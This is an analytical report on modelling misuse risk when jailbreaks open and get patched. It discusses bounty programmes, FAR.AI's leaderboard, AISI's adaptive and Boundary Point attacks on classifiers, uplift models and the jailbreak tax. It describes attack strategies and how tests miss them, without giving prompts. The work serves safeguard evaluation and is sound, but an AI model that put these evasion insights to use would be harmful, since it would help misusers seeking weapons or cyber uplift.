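The lifetimes of software flaws don't apply to jailbreaks. Software can contain the same flaw for a decade, but AI companies replace their main models every few months, and judging by 0DIN's counts, a new model often happens to resist old jailbreaks. A private jailbreak would have to survive many such changes to last 6.9 years.

Jailbreak patches also reach users differently from software patches, which only work once people install them. Arbaugh and colleagues found that many people didn't. They studied break-ins reported to the CERT Coordination Center between 1996 and 1999 through three common flaws. In each case, a patch had been available for at least a month before the reported break-ins rose sharply. Break-ins through a flaw in phf, a web server program, rose sharply only six months after the fix came out and then continued for another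 two years. The researchers concluded that proper maintenance could have prevented almost all the reported break-ins. When a developer hosts the model itself, it can update the safeguards for everyone at once, so most of this long tail of exploitation after a fix disappears.

Jailbreaks are worse in another way, because they can be used as soon as somebody finds them. A software flaw first has to be turned into an exploit, which delays its use, though more than 70% of the exploits in Ablon's data took a month or less to develop.

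Break-ins through phf also became widespread only after an attack tool appeared. The finder published the flaw in February 1996, the first known attack script appeared in June, and break-ins rose sharply in August. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that the main trigger for widespread attacks was automation, which lets people with little skill use a flaw, and that disclosure alone had less effect. A universal jailbreak posted as a template with a blank for the request is already that kind of tool, so a developer can't count on having a few months between publication and widespread use.

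Finally, a software patch usually removes the flaw completely, although Bilge and Dumitras cite a study suggesting that over 10% of security patches have bugs of their own. Retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to work. When the window ends therefore depends on how many answers the misuser needs, and a modeller has to choose a success rate below which the jailbreak counts as fixed.

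### When both sides choose their timing

Models that assume random arrivals leave out strategy. A criminal with a private jailbreak can wait for a good moment to use it, and a developer can update its safeguards even when it hasn't seen an attack. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) analyses a game that captures part of this strategic behaviour.

An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can move at any time, and a move always takes control but carries a penalty. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player learns who was in control only by moving. If he already had control, the move was wasted. Each player's score is the share of time he is in control minus his average penalty for moving.

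If neither player gets any information about the other's moves, moving at regular intervals from a random starting point beats every other schedule with the same average frequency and random, independent gaps. But a regular schedule is dangerous for a defender whose opponent can learn it. Suppose both sides move once a month. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule takes control, on average, halfway between two of the defender's moves, so he is in control 50% of the time. If he learns the schedule, he can move just after the defender each month and be in control nearly 100% of the time. If the defender instead waits a random time between moves, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of a month, knowing when she last moved doesn't help the attacker, and he is in control about 63% of the time.

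Random timing therefore protects the defender against an informed attacker, although she does worse with it against an ignorant one. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiments, a defender facing an informed attacker did even better when she waited a fixed time plus a random time between moves.

Fixed update schedules can leave jailbreaks usable for longer than a model with random arrivals would suggest. If a company retrains its classifier every Monday and attackers notice, they can start using a new jailbreak just after an update and have nearly a full week before the next one. If they started at random times, they would have half a week on average. A developer can avoid this problem by varying the schedule or by updating as soon as it detects an attack.

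In the game, moving faster can also lower the discovery rate. A defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up, because he no longer holds the resource long enough to cover his costs. This is worthwhile for her only if her moves cost much less than his. Suppose a criminal must spend $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, the figure from FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and access earns him an invented $20,000 a month. A jailbreak that lasts a month earns him $6,000 after costs, but one that lasts a week loses him $9,000, so he would stop looking. In that case halving W would also lower λ, and the earlier table would understate the benefit of fast fixes. But fast fixes deter only people who care about money and have to pay for the search themselves. A terrorist might be willing to pay $14,000 for one conversation, and copying a public jailbreak costs nothing.

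Regularly scheduled classifier updates could also limit how long private jailbreaks last. In the arrival model, a private jailbreak stays open until the developer finds out about it. A *FlipIt* defender moves without knowing whether anyone has taken control, just as a company might make its staff change their passwords every few months in case someone has stolen one. How much scheduled updates would help depends on how often they break jailbreaks they weren't designed to fix, and there is little data on that beyond 0DIN's counts.

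The basic game overstates the effect of such changes because a move always restores control. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a more realistic variant in which the defender can either patch a machine or reinstall its software. Patching takes less effort but doesn't remove an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw. Blocking one known prompt resembles patching, while redesigning a classifier is closer to reinstalling.

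In other respects, the attacker has an easier task than in the basic game. He can find out whether his jailbreak still works by trying it, much as a password thief can try to log in. Van Dijk and colleagues discuss the password case, in which the attacker can check who is in control and the defender can't. The developer can at least make checking risky by banning accounts that send a jailbreak it has already patched.

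Other researchers have extended the game. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) replaces the single resource with several, which suits an AI system with layers of safeguards. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* gives the attacker a random search time that the defender tries to learn, so it combines strategic timing with something like random arrivals.

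None of this supplies better numbers for a risk estimate. The main results also assume a defender who follows a fixed or random schedule and doesn't react to attacks, while most jailbreak patches are reactions to attacks. Van Dijk and colleagues conjectured that a defender who uses feedback could do better, but didn't prove it. *FlipIt* is most useful as a check on the simpler model, because it identifies cases where λ and W depend on each other or on what attackers know.

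### Which inputs can be measured

Developers could already measure the window for public jailbreaks, from the date of the post to the date of a fix that holds up in later tests. They could also count public jailbreaks, although a few months of counts gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Suppose a company sees three in six months. The average is 0.5 a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. With a window of a week, the share of time with a jailbreak open could be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

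The developer can also measure how well a fix covers variants of a jailbreak by paying new testers to attack the system after each fix and recording which variants get through. It would still have to guess how many variants real attackers would bother to try.

Private jailbreaks are harder to model, but once a developer learns of one, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old download records. The earliest use it finds would give a minimum for how long the jailbreak was known before the developer learned of it, though the search can only go back as far as the logs do. This method would miss jailbreaks the developer never learns of, so any estimate of the rate of private discoveries remains a guess and is probably too low.

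Experts on bioweapons or cybercrime have to estimate how long a misuser would wait and how many weeks of help a campaign would need, because researchers can't measure these by studying jailbreaks. The difference between 96% and 5% in the worked example depends on these two figures.

The model also doesn't usefully describe people who can make their own jailbreaks. Someone as skilled as AISI's expert testers doesn't have to wait for a jailbreak to become available, so the relevant quantity is how many hours they need to make each new one.

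## Why does a single test result mislead a risk estimate?

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard lets through 1% of harmful requests while it holds, and all of them during the 10% of the time when a jailbreak is open. A tester who tries it on a good day measures 1%. A misuser who turns up at a random moment has a much better chance:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

A misuser who waits for a working jailbreak gets nearly 100% of his requests answered. All three cases involve the same safeguard and differ only in timing.

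The tester would probably measure 1% even on a day when a jailbreak is open, because a test reveals a jailbreak only if the tester happens to use it. Someone with a private jailbreak has no reason to share it. A company could run the same prompts every morning for a year, measure 1% each time and wrongly conclude that its safeguard never weakened.

### Why averaging doesn't repair the estimate

The obvious correction is to use 10.9% instead of 1%. This works only if people spread their attempts evenly over time. In general:

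share of attempts that succeed = (1 − a) × 1% + a × 100%

Here a is the share of attempts that people make while a jailbreak is open. If they try at a constant rate, a is 10% and the result is 10.9%. A surge of attempts during openings, like the one after software flaws become public, raises the result, which reaches 100% if everybody waits for an opening. Testing the safeguard can't measure a, because a depends on how misusers behave.

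Averaging also gives the wrong estimate of campaign harm, even if attempts are evenly spread. At a steady 10.9% success rate, a group that needs 20 answers would have to make about 183 requests. But it actually needs 20 requests if a jailbreak is open and about 2,000 if none is. A group that makes 2,000 suspicious requests will probably lose its accounts, while one that makes 20 may well escape notice.

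The error is even larger for someone who needs all 20 requests to succeed. Someone who arrives at a random time has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak open, and all 20 requests then succeed if it stays open long enough. If each request instead had an independent 10.9% chance of success, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be less than one in a billion billion.

### What "no jailbreak found" supports

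Several of the most reassuring test results are zeros: skilled people searched for a long time and found no universal jailbreak. A simple formula shows how much protection a zero can establish. If people find jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour of searching, the chance of finding none in H hours is exp(−rH). This falls to 5% when rH is about 3, so:

95% upper bound on the discovery rate after H hours with no finds ≈ 3/H

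Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's early Constitutional Classifiers by inviting 405 people to attack them through HackerOne, a platform for paying outside security researchers, and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated. A successful jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Participants spent an estimated total of over 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions.

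With H = 3,000, the upper bound is one find per 1,000 hours. Suppose outsiders spend 2,000 comparable hours a month attacking the system after release. (This number is invented, and developers don't publish a real one.) The test result is then consistent with up to two new universal jailbreaks a month. If each stayed open for a week, at least one could be open up to 39% of the time.

Two a month is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. The test rules out a rate of ten a month with great confidence if the hours are comparable, but it can't show that the rate is close to zero.

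The number of hours is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from usage logs and adjusted it using the hours participants reported. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which would put the ceiling between 0.8 and 1.9 a month. They warn that relying on self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats all hours as equal. Divided among 183 people, 3,000 hours is about 16 hours each, and even the central estimate is only 26 hours each. The test was therefore good at finding jailbreaks that many people could discover in a few days, but it had little chance of finding one that takes a skilled person months, however many people took part.

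### What the zero left out

One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let people receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this report, because the classifier itself had worked. Leaving it out makes sense for judging a classifier, but a misuser can exploit a failure in any part of the system. Counting this find makes the upper bound about 4.7/H, which raises the ceiling from 2 to about 3.2 a month.

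The zero also depends on how much detail the researchers required in an answer. At the half-detail standard, nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions, though many of those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned that long, rambling answers scored well. At the stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unrestricted model gave, no report got answers to more than five.

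The tested system was a prototype that refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that refused far less often and did better on a sample of the prompts from the bounty programme. But nobody in the programme had attacked that version, so the 3,000 hours don't directly bound how quickly people would find a new jailbreak in it.

Sharma and colleagues also used their result in a small risk model that treated a complex scientific process as a series of steps. Since the most successful participant had succeeded on six of the ten questions at the stricter standard, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. With 20 independent steps, the chance of a detailed answer every time would be about 1 in 27,000. They concluded that the classifiers could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long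 processes, though they stressed that the model was only illustrative. The estimate depends heavily on the steps being independent, and that assumption fails as soon as somebody finds a universal jailbreak, because all 20 steps then become easy at once.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that by February 2026, over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced one fully successful attack on Constitutional Classifiers. At the assumed 2,000 hours a month, that is about 0.5 successful attacks a month, with an upper bound of about 2.6. This upper bound is higher than the one after 3,000 hours with no successful attacks, despite the additional testing.

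AISI then broke the classifiers with the automated technique named in the article's title. The technique took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Using it against the classifiers then cost about $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Thousands of hours of short attempts by many people had provided little information about an attack that took one expert team months to build. AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop attackers with less skill and time, and the earlier result of zero is still relevant to those attackers.

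### FAR.AI's leaderboard: 448 jailbreaks or none

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026 compares four leading models using the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

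The attacks covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI filtered them in three stages. For a given model and domain, an attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it passed the last stage in at least one domain.

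| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The rule for zeros applies to attacks as well as hours. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all such attacks are. But the 67 techniques can form over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal. Finding no universal attacks among the expert's 500 is stronger evidence, because 77% of those attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones.

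FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 from the same rule, so the figure depends on how much testing it did. If it had run twice as many attacks without success, the figure would have roughly doubled, though the models would have been no stronger. Grok 4.5's biology safeguards have the same minimum of $14,200, because no attack was universal there either. The figure also assumes that an attacker has FAR.AI's tools and searches the same way. Treating it as the price of a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be a mistake.

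Grading errors may also partly explain the biology results. Language models graded the answers, and when FAR.AI's staff checked a sample, the graders had missed a third of the successful jailbreak attempts in biology. If they missed successes at the same rate for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The error rate probably varied between attacks, and ten expert-guided attacks did pass the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it would be with accurate grading.

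### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found some in every round of its own cyber tests, often within hours. Their results also differed on the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found none, while AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

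These results are compatible, mainly because FAR.AI ran a fixed test and AISI an adaptive one. In a fixed test, the testers choose their attacks in advance and don't change them. In an adaptive test, they see what the system blocks and keep changing the attack until something gets through. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them on so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work particularly well on the best-defended systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, also reports that strong adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks.

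AISI also had inside information that misusers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's safeguard policy. FAR.AI tested the model later, in the week after its launch, when the system had already benefited from AISI's work.

The tasks also differed. FAR.AI sent each attack as one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. Some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed exploits for them. These long tasks are closer to the cyber campaigns that worry OpenAI most.

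FAR.AI's result of zero is therefore more useful for estimating risk from misusers who copy techniques from forums and give up when those fail. AISI's results are more relevant to a skilled team with time to study the system, though such a team would need longer without AISI's inside information and might lose accounts while trying.

It is hard to say how much longer ordinary users would take than AISI to find a jailbreak, and the estimated discovery rate depends heavily on the answer. Suppose AISI needed ten hours for each jailbreak (an invented figure). If outsiders worked equally fast for a total of 2,000 hours a month, they would find 200 a month, whereas the ceiling from Anthropic's bounty programme was two a month. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the systems and domains differ, and 200 is surely far too high for ordinary users. But anyone who turns test hours into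 a discovery rate has to decide how many hours of an ordinary user's time equal one of AISI's, and there seems to be no published measurement to base this on.

### Scores that are too good, and scores that are too bad

A test can overstate a safeguard's strength even on the day it takes place, for example by using attacks that the developer has already patched. OpenAI reported a 0% success rate for its own best automated attack. This confirms that the fix worked, but it provides almost no evidence about resistance to other jailbreaks, because OpenAI knew about this attack when it made the fix.

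Tests that use published jailbreaks have the same weakness. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work badly because companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so in most cases they adapted the underlying idea instead. A test built from exact copies would mostly have measured how well companies patch prompts shared on social media. Young's tests of public guards showed that a guard can do much worse on new prompts than on published ones.

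A developer can also train on the test itself. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication to help them fix the problems. This was responsible, but it makes later scores harder to interpret. If Grok does much better next time, its safeguards may have improved in general, or SpaceXAI may have trained them on these 67 techniques. Training on the techniques would still be useful, since misusers can find them online. FAR.AI plans to revise its set of attacks, which should help to distinguish general improvement from training on the test.

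Some tests make a safeguard look weaker than it is. UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries, made from accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many flagged requests would probably have led to bans long before the attack succeeded. An attacker could keep opening new accounts, perhaps as cheaply as Trim did, but replacing banned accounts takes time and gives the company more chances to notice a pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since developed specific countermeasures, so AISI's score is out of date.

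### What a single score is good for

A single score is often enough to rank systems tested at about the same time with the same attacks. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings behind their cost estimates, the estimate for a typical domain ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, and the other two always cost far more. FAR.AI had tested Gemini two weeks before the rest, which is long enough for a company to update a classifier but probably not long enough to explain a difference of 249 to zero.

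Finer rankings are less reliable. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5's weakest domain was cyber, where a universal jailbreak cost $24. That figure is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also uses a method that adjusts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one works reliably. That method puts the cyber figure at $206, making cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found jailbreaks.

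A single test can also expose a weak safeguard cheaply. A test with no successful attacks is hard to interpret, but finding a universal jailbreak for $58 shows clearly that the safeguard was failing at the time. Even random search exposed weaknesses well. Across the five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, its success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of expert-guided attacks, so domains that were weak against one were nearly always weak against the other. A developer could therefore run the cheap random test after every update and reserve expert testing for systems that pass.

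Repeating the same test on a new version can also show which domains have improved. Using expert-guided attacks, FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many or more on the newer model. A single number for the whole model would not have shown this difference between domains.

Finally, a modeller can use a score to set an upper bound on risk by making a pessimistic assumption wherever there is doubt. For the July version of Grok 4.5, that could mean assuming that the safeguards stop nobody willing to spend $58, and for Anthropic's prototype, using two jailbreaks a month instead of zero. In the illustration at the start, it would mean using 100%. If the expected harm is acceptable even then, the modeller doesn't need to find out how often jailbreaks are open. If it isn't, the bound doesn't help much, because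 the pessimistic figure would be 100% both for a safeguard that fails a tenth of the time and for one that never works.

### What a score needs before anyone can use it

To use a score in a risk estimate, a modeller needs to know the test date, the exact version of the system, the attackers' skill and effort, and whether the defence was changing at the time. The version matters because even a recent score can go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, and the biology result from that test covers a classifier that Anthropic replaced within weeks.

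The three main tests differ on almost every point:

| | Anthropic's bounty programme | FAR.AI's leaderboard | AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Results published January 2025 | Week of July 13, 2026 (Gemini: week of June 29) | Mostly before launch on July 9, 2026 |
| System | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four models, through the companies' own interfaces for developers | GPT-5.6 with its cyber safeguards |
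| Effort | Over 3,000 estimated hours | 1,500 fixed attacks per model | Several rounds, often only hours per jailbreak |
| Attackers | About 183 people, from newcomers to experienced red-teamers | Random search and one expert's list | Government experts with inside information |
| Was the defence changing? | No changes reported | Companies could change it at any time | Yes, between rounds |
| Universal jailbreaks | None counted | 448, 249, 0 and 0 | Some in every round |

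Testers most easily overlook whether the defence was changing during the test. In the 3/H bound, H counts only the hours testers have spent on the current version without finding a jailbreak, so each fix resets it to zero. If the developer fixes every jailbreak as soon as testers report it, the test ends with no known jailbreaks open, even if H is close to zero. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, but when it made its last fix for AISI's findings, AISI had spent no time attacking the resulting version.

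A developer could avoid this problem by freezing the system for a final round of an agreed length and publishing the hours of testing since the last fix. If testers found no jailbreaks in a 300-hour round, and people outside spent 2,000 hours a month searching, the ceiling would be 20 new jailbreaks a month. Lowering the ceiling to one a month would take 6,000 hours of testing without a find, and the developer couldn't change the safeguards during that time.

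## How does changing safeguard strength enter a quantitative estimate of misuse risk?

A risk estimate can treat safeguards as a delay. Someone who wants an AI system's help with a weapon has to spend time getting past refusals, classifiers and bans, and the longer that takes, the fewer people get far enough to do harm. A jailbreak shortens the delay, and patching the jailbreak restores it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds on this idea with an uplift model, which calculates how much an AI system adds to the expected harm from misuse.

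The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts only attempts at large-scale harm that take more than two weeks.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The method starts with a test of the safeguards:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that a misuser would need answered.

2. Red-teamers try to get the answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards).

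3. The results give each red-teamer an evasion cost curve, which shows how many requests he had answered after a given time spent getting past the safeguards.

4. The developer adds the time lost to bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

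5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.

Experts then estimate how many attempts people make each year (a), the damage per success (D) and how long misusers are willing to keep trying, which the model describes with a distribution f(t). They also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after t months of work. There are three versions of p(t): p_none without the AI system, p_pre with the system but no safeguards, and p_post with both. The uplift is a difference between two risks:

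uplift = R_post − R_none

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integrals average the chance of success over the lengths of time that misusers might spend. The paper prints the last equation with p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines R_none as the risk when nobody has deployed the AI assistant. With the printed equation, a system without safeguards would have an uplift of zero, and any safeguard that slowed people down would make the uplift negative.

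The safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a misuser makes per month with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get r answers past the safeguards. In the equation, a given number of answers gives him the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but he takes longer to get those answers when there are safeguards. If he makes 60 requests a month and evading the safeguards adds two months for every 60 answers, he needs three months to get the 60 answers he could have got in one month from an unguarded model.

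E(r) varies from person to person, so a modeller shouldn't replace it with its average. Suppose an unguarded model gives a 2% chance of success per month of work, and everyone works for six months. If the safeguards slow everyone threefold, the chance of success is 4%. If they slow half of the people fivefold and the other half not at all, the average slowdown is still threefold, but the average chance is 7.2%. The people who aren't slowed account for five-sixths of the successes.

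The equations can also overstate the benefit of safeguards. If safeguards slow a misuser enough, p_post falls below p_none and the uplift becomes negative, which implies that the AI system reduces risk by wasting misusers' time. This might happen with a few stubborn people, but most would stop using the system. A cautious modeller should therefore keep p_post at or above p_none.

### A jailbreak in the middle of an attempt

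This example uses the same hypothetical numbers, but the safeguards change during the attempt. With an unguarded model, a person has a 2% chance of success per month of work. The safeguards slow progress threefold, and an attempt lasts six months. The last column also assumes that the same person would have a 3% chance of success without any AI system.

| What happens during the attempt | Equivalent months with an unguarded model | Chance of success | Uplift |
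|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards hold | 2 | 4% | 1 point |
| A jailbreak opens at month 3 and the developer fixes it after one month | 2.7 | 5.3% | 2.3 points |
| The same jailbreak opens and the developer never fixes it | 4 | 8% | 5 points |
| The model has no safeguards | 6 | 12% | 9 points |

In the second row, the misuser spends five months at a third of full speed and one month at full speed. Fixing the jailbreak after a month removes two-thirds of the extra risk it would otherwise have caused. The one-month jailbreak raises his chance of success by only a third but more than doubles the uplift, because the 3% chance he would have had anyway stays the same. An estimate of uplift is therefore more sensitive to jailbreaks than an estimate of total risk is.

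If at least one jailbreak is open for a share s of the time, the average chance of success in this example is 4% + 8% × s. We can take s from the arrival-and-repair model. With one new jailbreak every two months, each open for a week, at least one is open 12% of the time and the average chance of success is about 4.9%. If each stays open for a month, these figures rise to 39% and 7.1%.

This shortcut works only because the chance of success rises linearly. For some kinds of harm, a misuser may have no chance until he has made enough progress. If he needs the equivalent of three months with an unguarded model, six months with working safeguards are not enough, even if a jailbreak works for one of those months. A jailbreak that works for two of them is enough. The estimate then depends on how long each jailbreak lasts as well as on their total length.

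### Why the paper allows a month to respond

Clymer and colleagues propose three policies for keeping the risk below a threshold that the developer has chosen in advance:

- Test the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release, and release it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- Keep testing after release. Red-teamers should have months to search, and should be able to look for jailbreaks on social media or buy them on black markets, as a misuser could. A bug bounty could serve this purpose.
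- If the estimate shows that the risk will exceed the threshold, improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

The month is a grace period, the longest a developer allows itself between seeing risk rise and bringing it back down. To check whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated a sudden universal jailbreak. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and the safeguards stop working completely on a chosen date. Many runs of the simulation show how the yearly risk changes from that date. In the published example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that noticed the jailbreak at once and responded within a month would have had two months to spare.

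The delay exists because people need time to use the jailbreak. In the six-month illustration, an attempt that ends one month after the safeguards fail has had only one month at full speed, so its chance of success is 5.3%. The chance rises by 1.33 percentage points for each month later that an attempt ends, until it reaches 12%. If the threshold corresponds to 8%, the risk crosses it after three months. This delay matches the published example only because of the numbers chosen here.

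The simulation assumes that a jailbroken AI assistant behaves like the unguarded model, that a misuser's progress from any point depends only on how far they have got and which system they are using, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. It also keeps the uplift model's assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that misusers gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day.

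Several changes could make a month too long:

- Attempts could be shorter. In the illustration, the risk doubles after half the length of an attempt, so with two-week attempts it would double in a week.
- The risk could already be close to the threshold. If the threshold corresponded to 5% instead of 8%, the risk would cross it in about three weeks.
- The developer could learn of the jailbreak late. The grace period starts when the developer sees the risk rising, so a jailbreak that many novices had been sharing privately for three months would already have used up the whole delay.
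- Misusers could switch from other companies' models. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could shop around for a more helpful one. People who started from nothing would need months to finish, but someone who was nearly done with another model could finish within weeks.
- Misusers could save answers for later. At three answers a day, a six-month attempt uses about 540, and a program could collect that many in an afternoon. Most novices wouldn't know in advance what they would need to ask when an experiment failed, but those who did could get months of help from a one-day jailbreak.

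The length of real attempts is uncertain. Anthropic expected people seeking help with weapons to need "dozens of queries" over weeks if not months. At three answers a day, a person would get 60 answers in 20 days, so some shorter attempts could finish before the grace period ends.

A fix also doesn't bring the risk down at once, because misusers keep the progress they have made. If a jailbreak in the illustration is open for one month, attempts that end during the following five months still have a 5.3% chance of success. The chance falls back to 4% only seven months after the jailbreak opened. A developer therefore needs to leave enough room below the threshold for the rise during the grace period:

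room needed = fastest rise per month × (time to notice + grace period)

In the illustration, the chance rises by 1.33 percentage points a month, and the developer takes two weeks to notice and a month to respond, so it needs a margin of two percentage points. It would have to set its threshold at 6% or higher, or strengthen the safeguards to keep the chance below 4% in ordinary times.

The paper's pseudo-code overstates the risk after a jailbreak because it counts part of that risk twice. In the illustration, a misuser has a 2% chance of success when the jailbreak becomes available at month 3. The code correctly calculates that he would have reached 2% in one month with an unguarded model, then calculates his chance after four months with an unguarded model, which is 8%. That 8% already includes the first 2%, but the code adds the 2% again and returns 10%. If the published graph came from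 the same code, correcting the error would make the risk rise more slowly, so the error doesn't weaken the case for a one-month grace period.

Whether a developer can patch a jailbreak within a one-month grace period depends on the jailbreak. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 in less than a month, but a fundamentally new kind of attack may take longer to counter. The developer could then stay within the grace period only by restricting access. Without a government order like the one for Fable 5, it would have to give up revenue based on its own uncertain risk estimate.

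### How to test the patching itself

An ordinary red-team exercise understates how much patching helps. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its models every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. A real misuser with a universal jailbreak might use only a few answers before the next update, because he spends the rest of the day on practical work. A red-teamer has no such work and could use the same jailbreak to get through the whole list of requests in one sitting, which would make patching look almost useless.

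To correct this, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after a set number of answered requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most answers a misuser could benefit from in a day, which is three in the paper's example.

Red-teamers may also find so few jailbreaks that luck determines the result. So when one of them finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different member of the team. Each member then tries to keep jailbreaking the model after the patch. Seeing a patch stop nine people out of ten is much better evidence than seeing it stop one person. But the variants all come from the same jailbreak, so the test is less informative about how well patching works against other kinds of jailbreak.

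Daily updates are an optimistic assumption, since even Sangfor's automated retraining takes most of a day after its staff notice a threat. With weekly updates, the developer should allow red-teamers 21 answers between patches instead of three.

The test should also include jailbreaks that the developer fails to notice. In the example, the developer retrains on jailbreaks that its classifiers detect or that someone posts online or reports to it. If it also retrained on every successful red-team attack, it would be using information it wouldn't have about real misusers. A stricter test would hide successful attacks from the people doing the patching unless the normal channels would have revealed them.

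### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

The simulation assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as one without safeguards. But many jailbreaks make a model less accurate, for example because it has to decode a cipher while solving the problem. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If it were large and reliable, developers could lower their risk estimates to account for it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They used five sets of harmless biology questions and tried ten ways of asking for each answer, keeping the one that worked best, as an attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as it needed. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at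 decoding ciphers.

The average probably overstates the performance loss relevant to misuse risk, because most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. But AISI's automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the latest biology classifier on 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. It adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the main model can largely ignore the addition. Attacks that were better at fooling the classifier didn't reduce accuracy any more than the others.

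The size of the loss depends on the attack, the model and the task, so these results don't necessarily contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who found large losses on Claude Opus 4. Zhu and colleagues also found bigger losses on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out a biology task as an agent, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. This is the best evidence that jailbreaks make models worse at the long tasks involved in campaign harm, but it comes from a single task.

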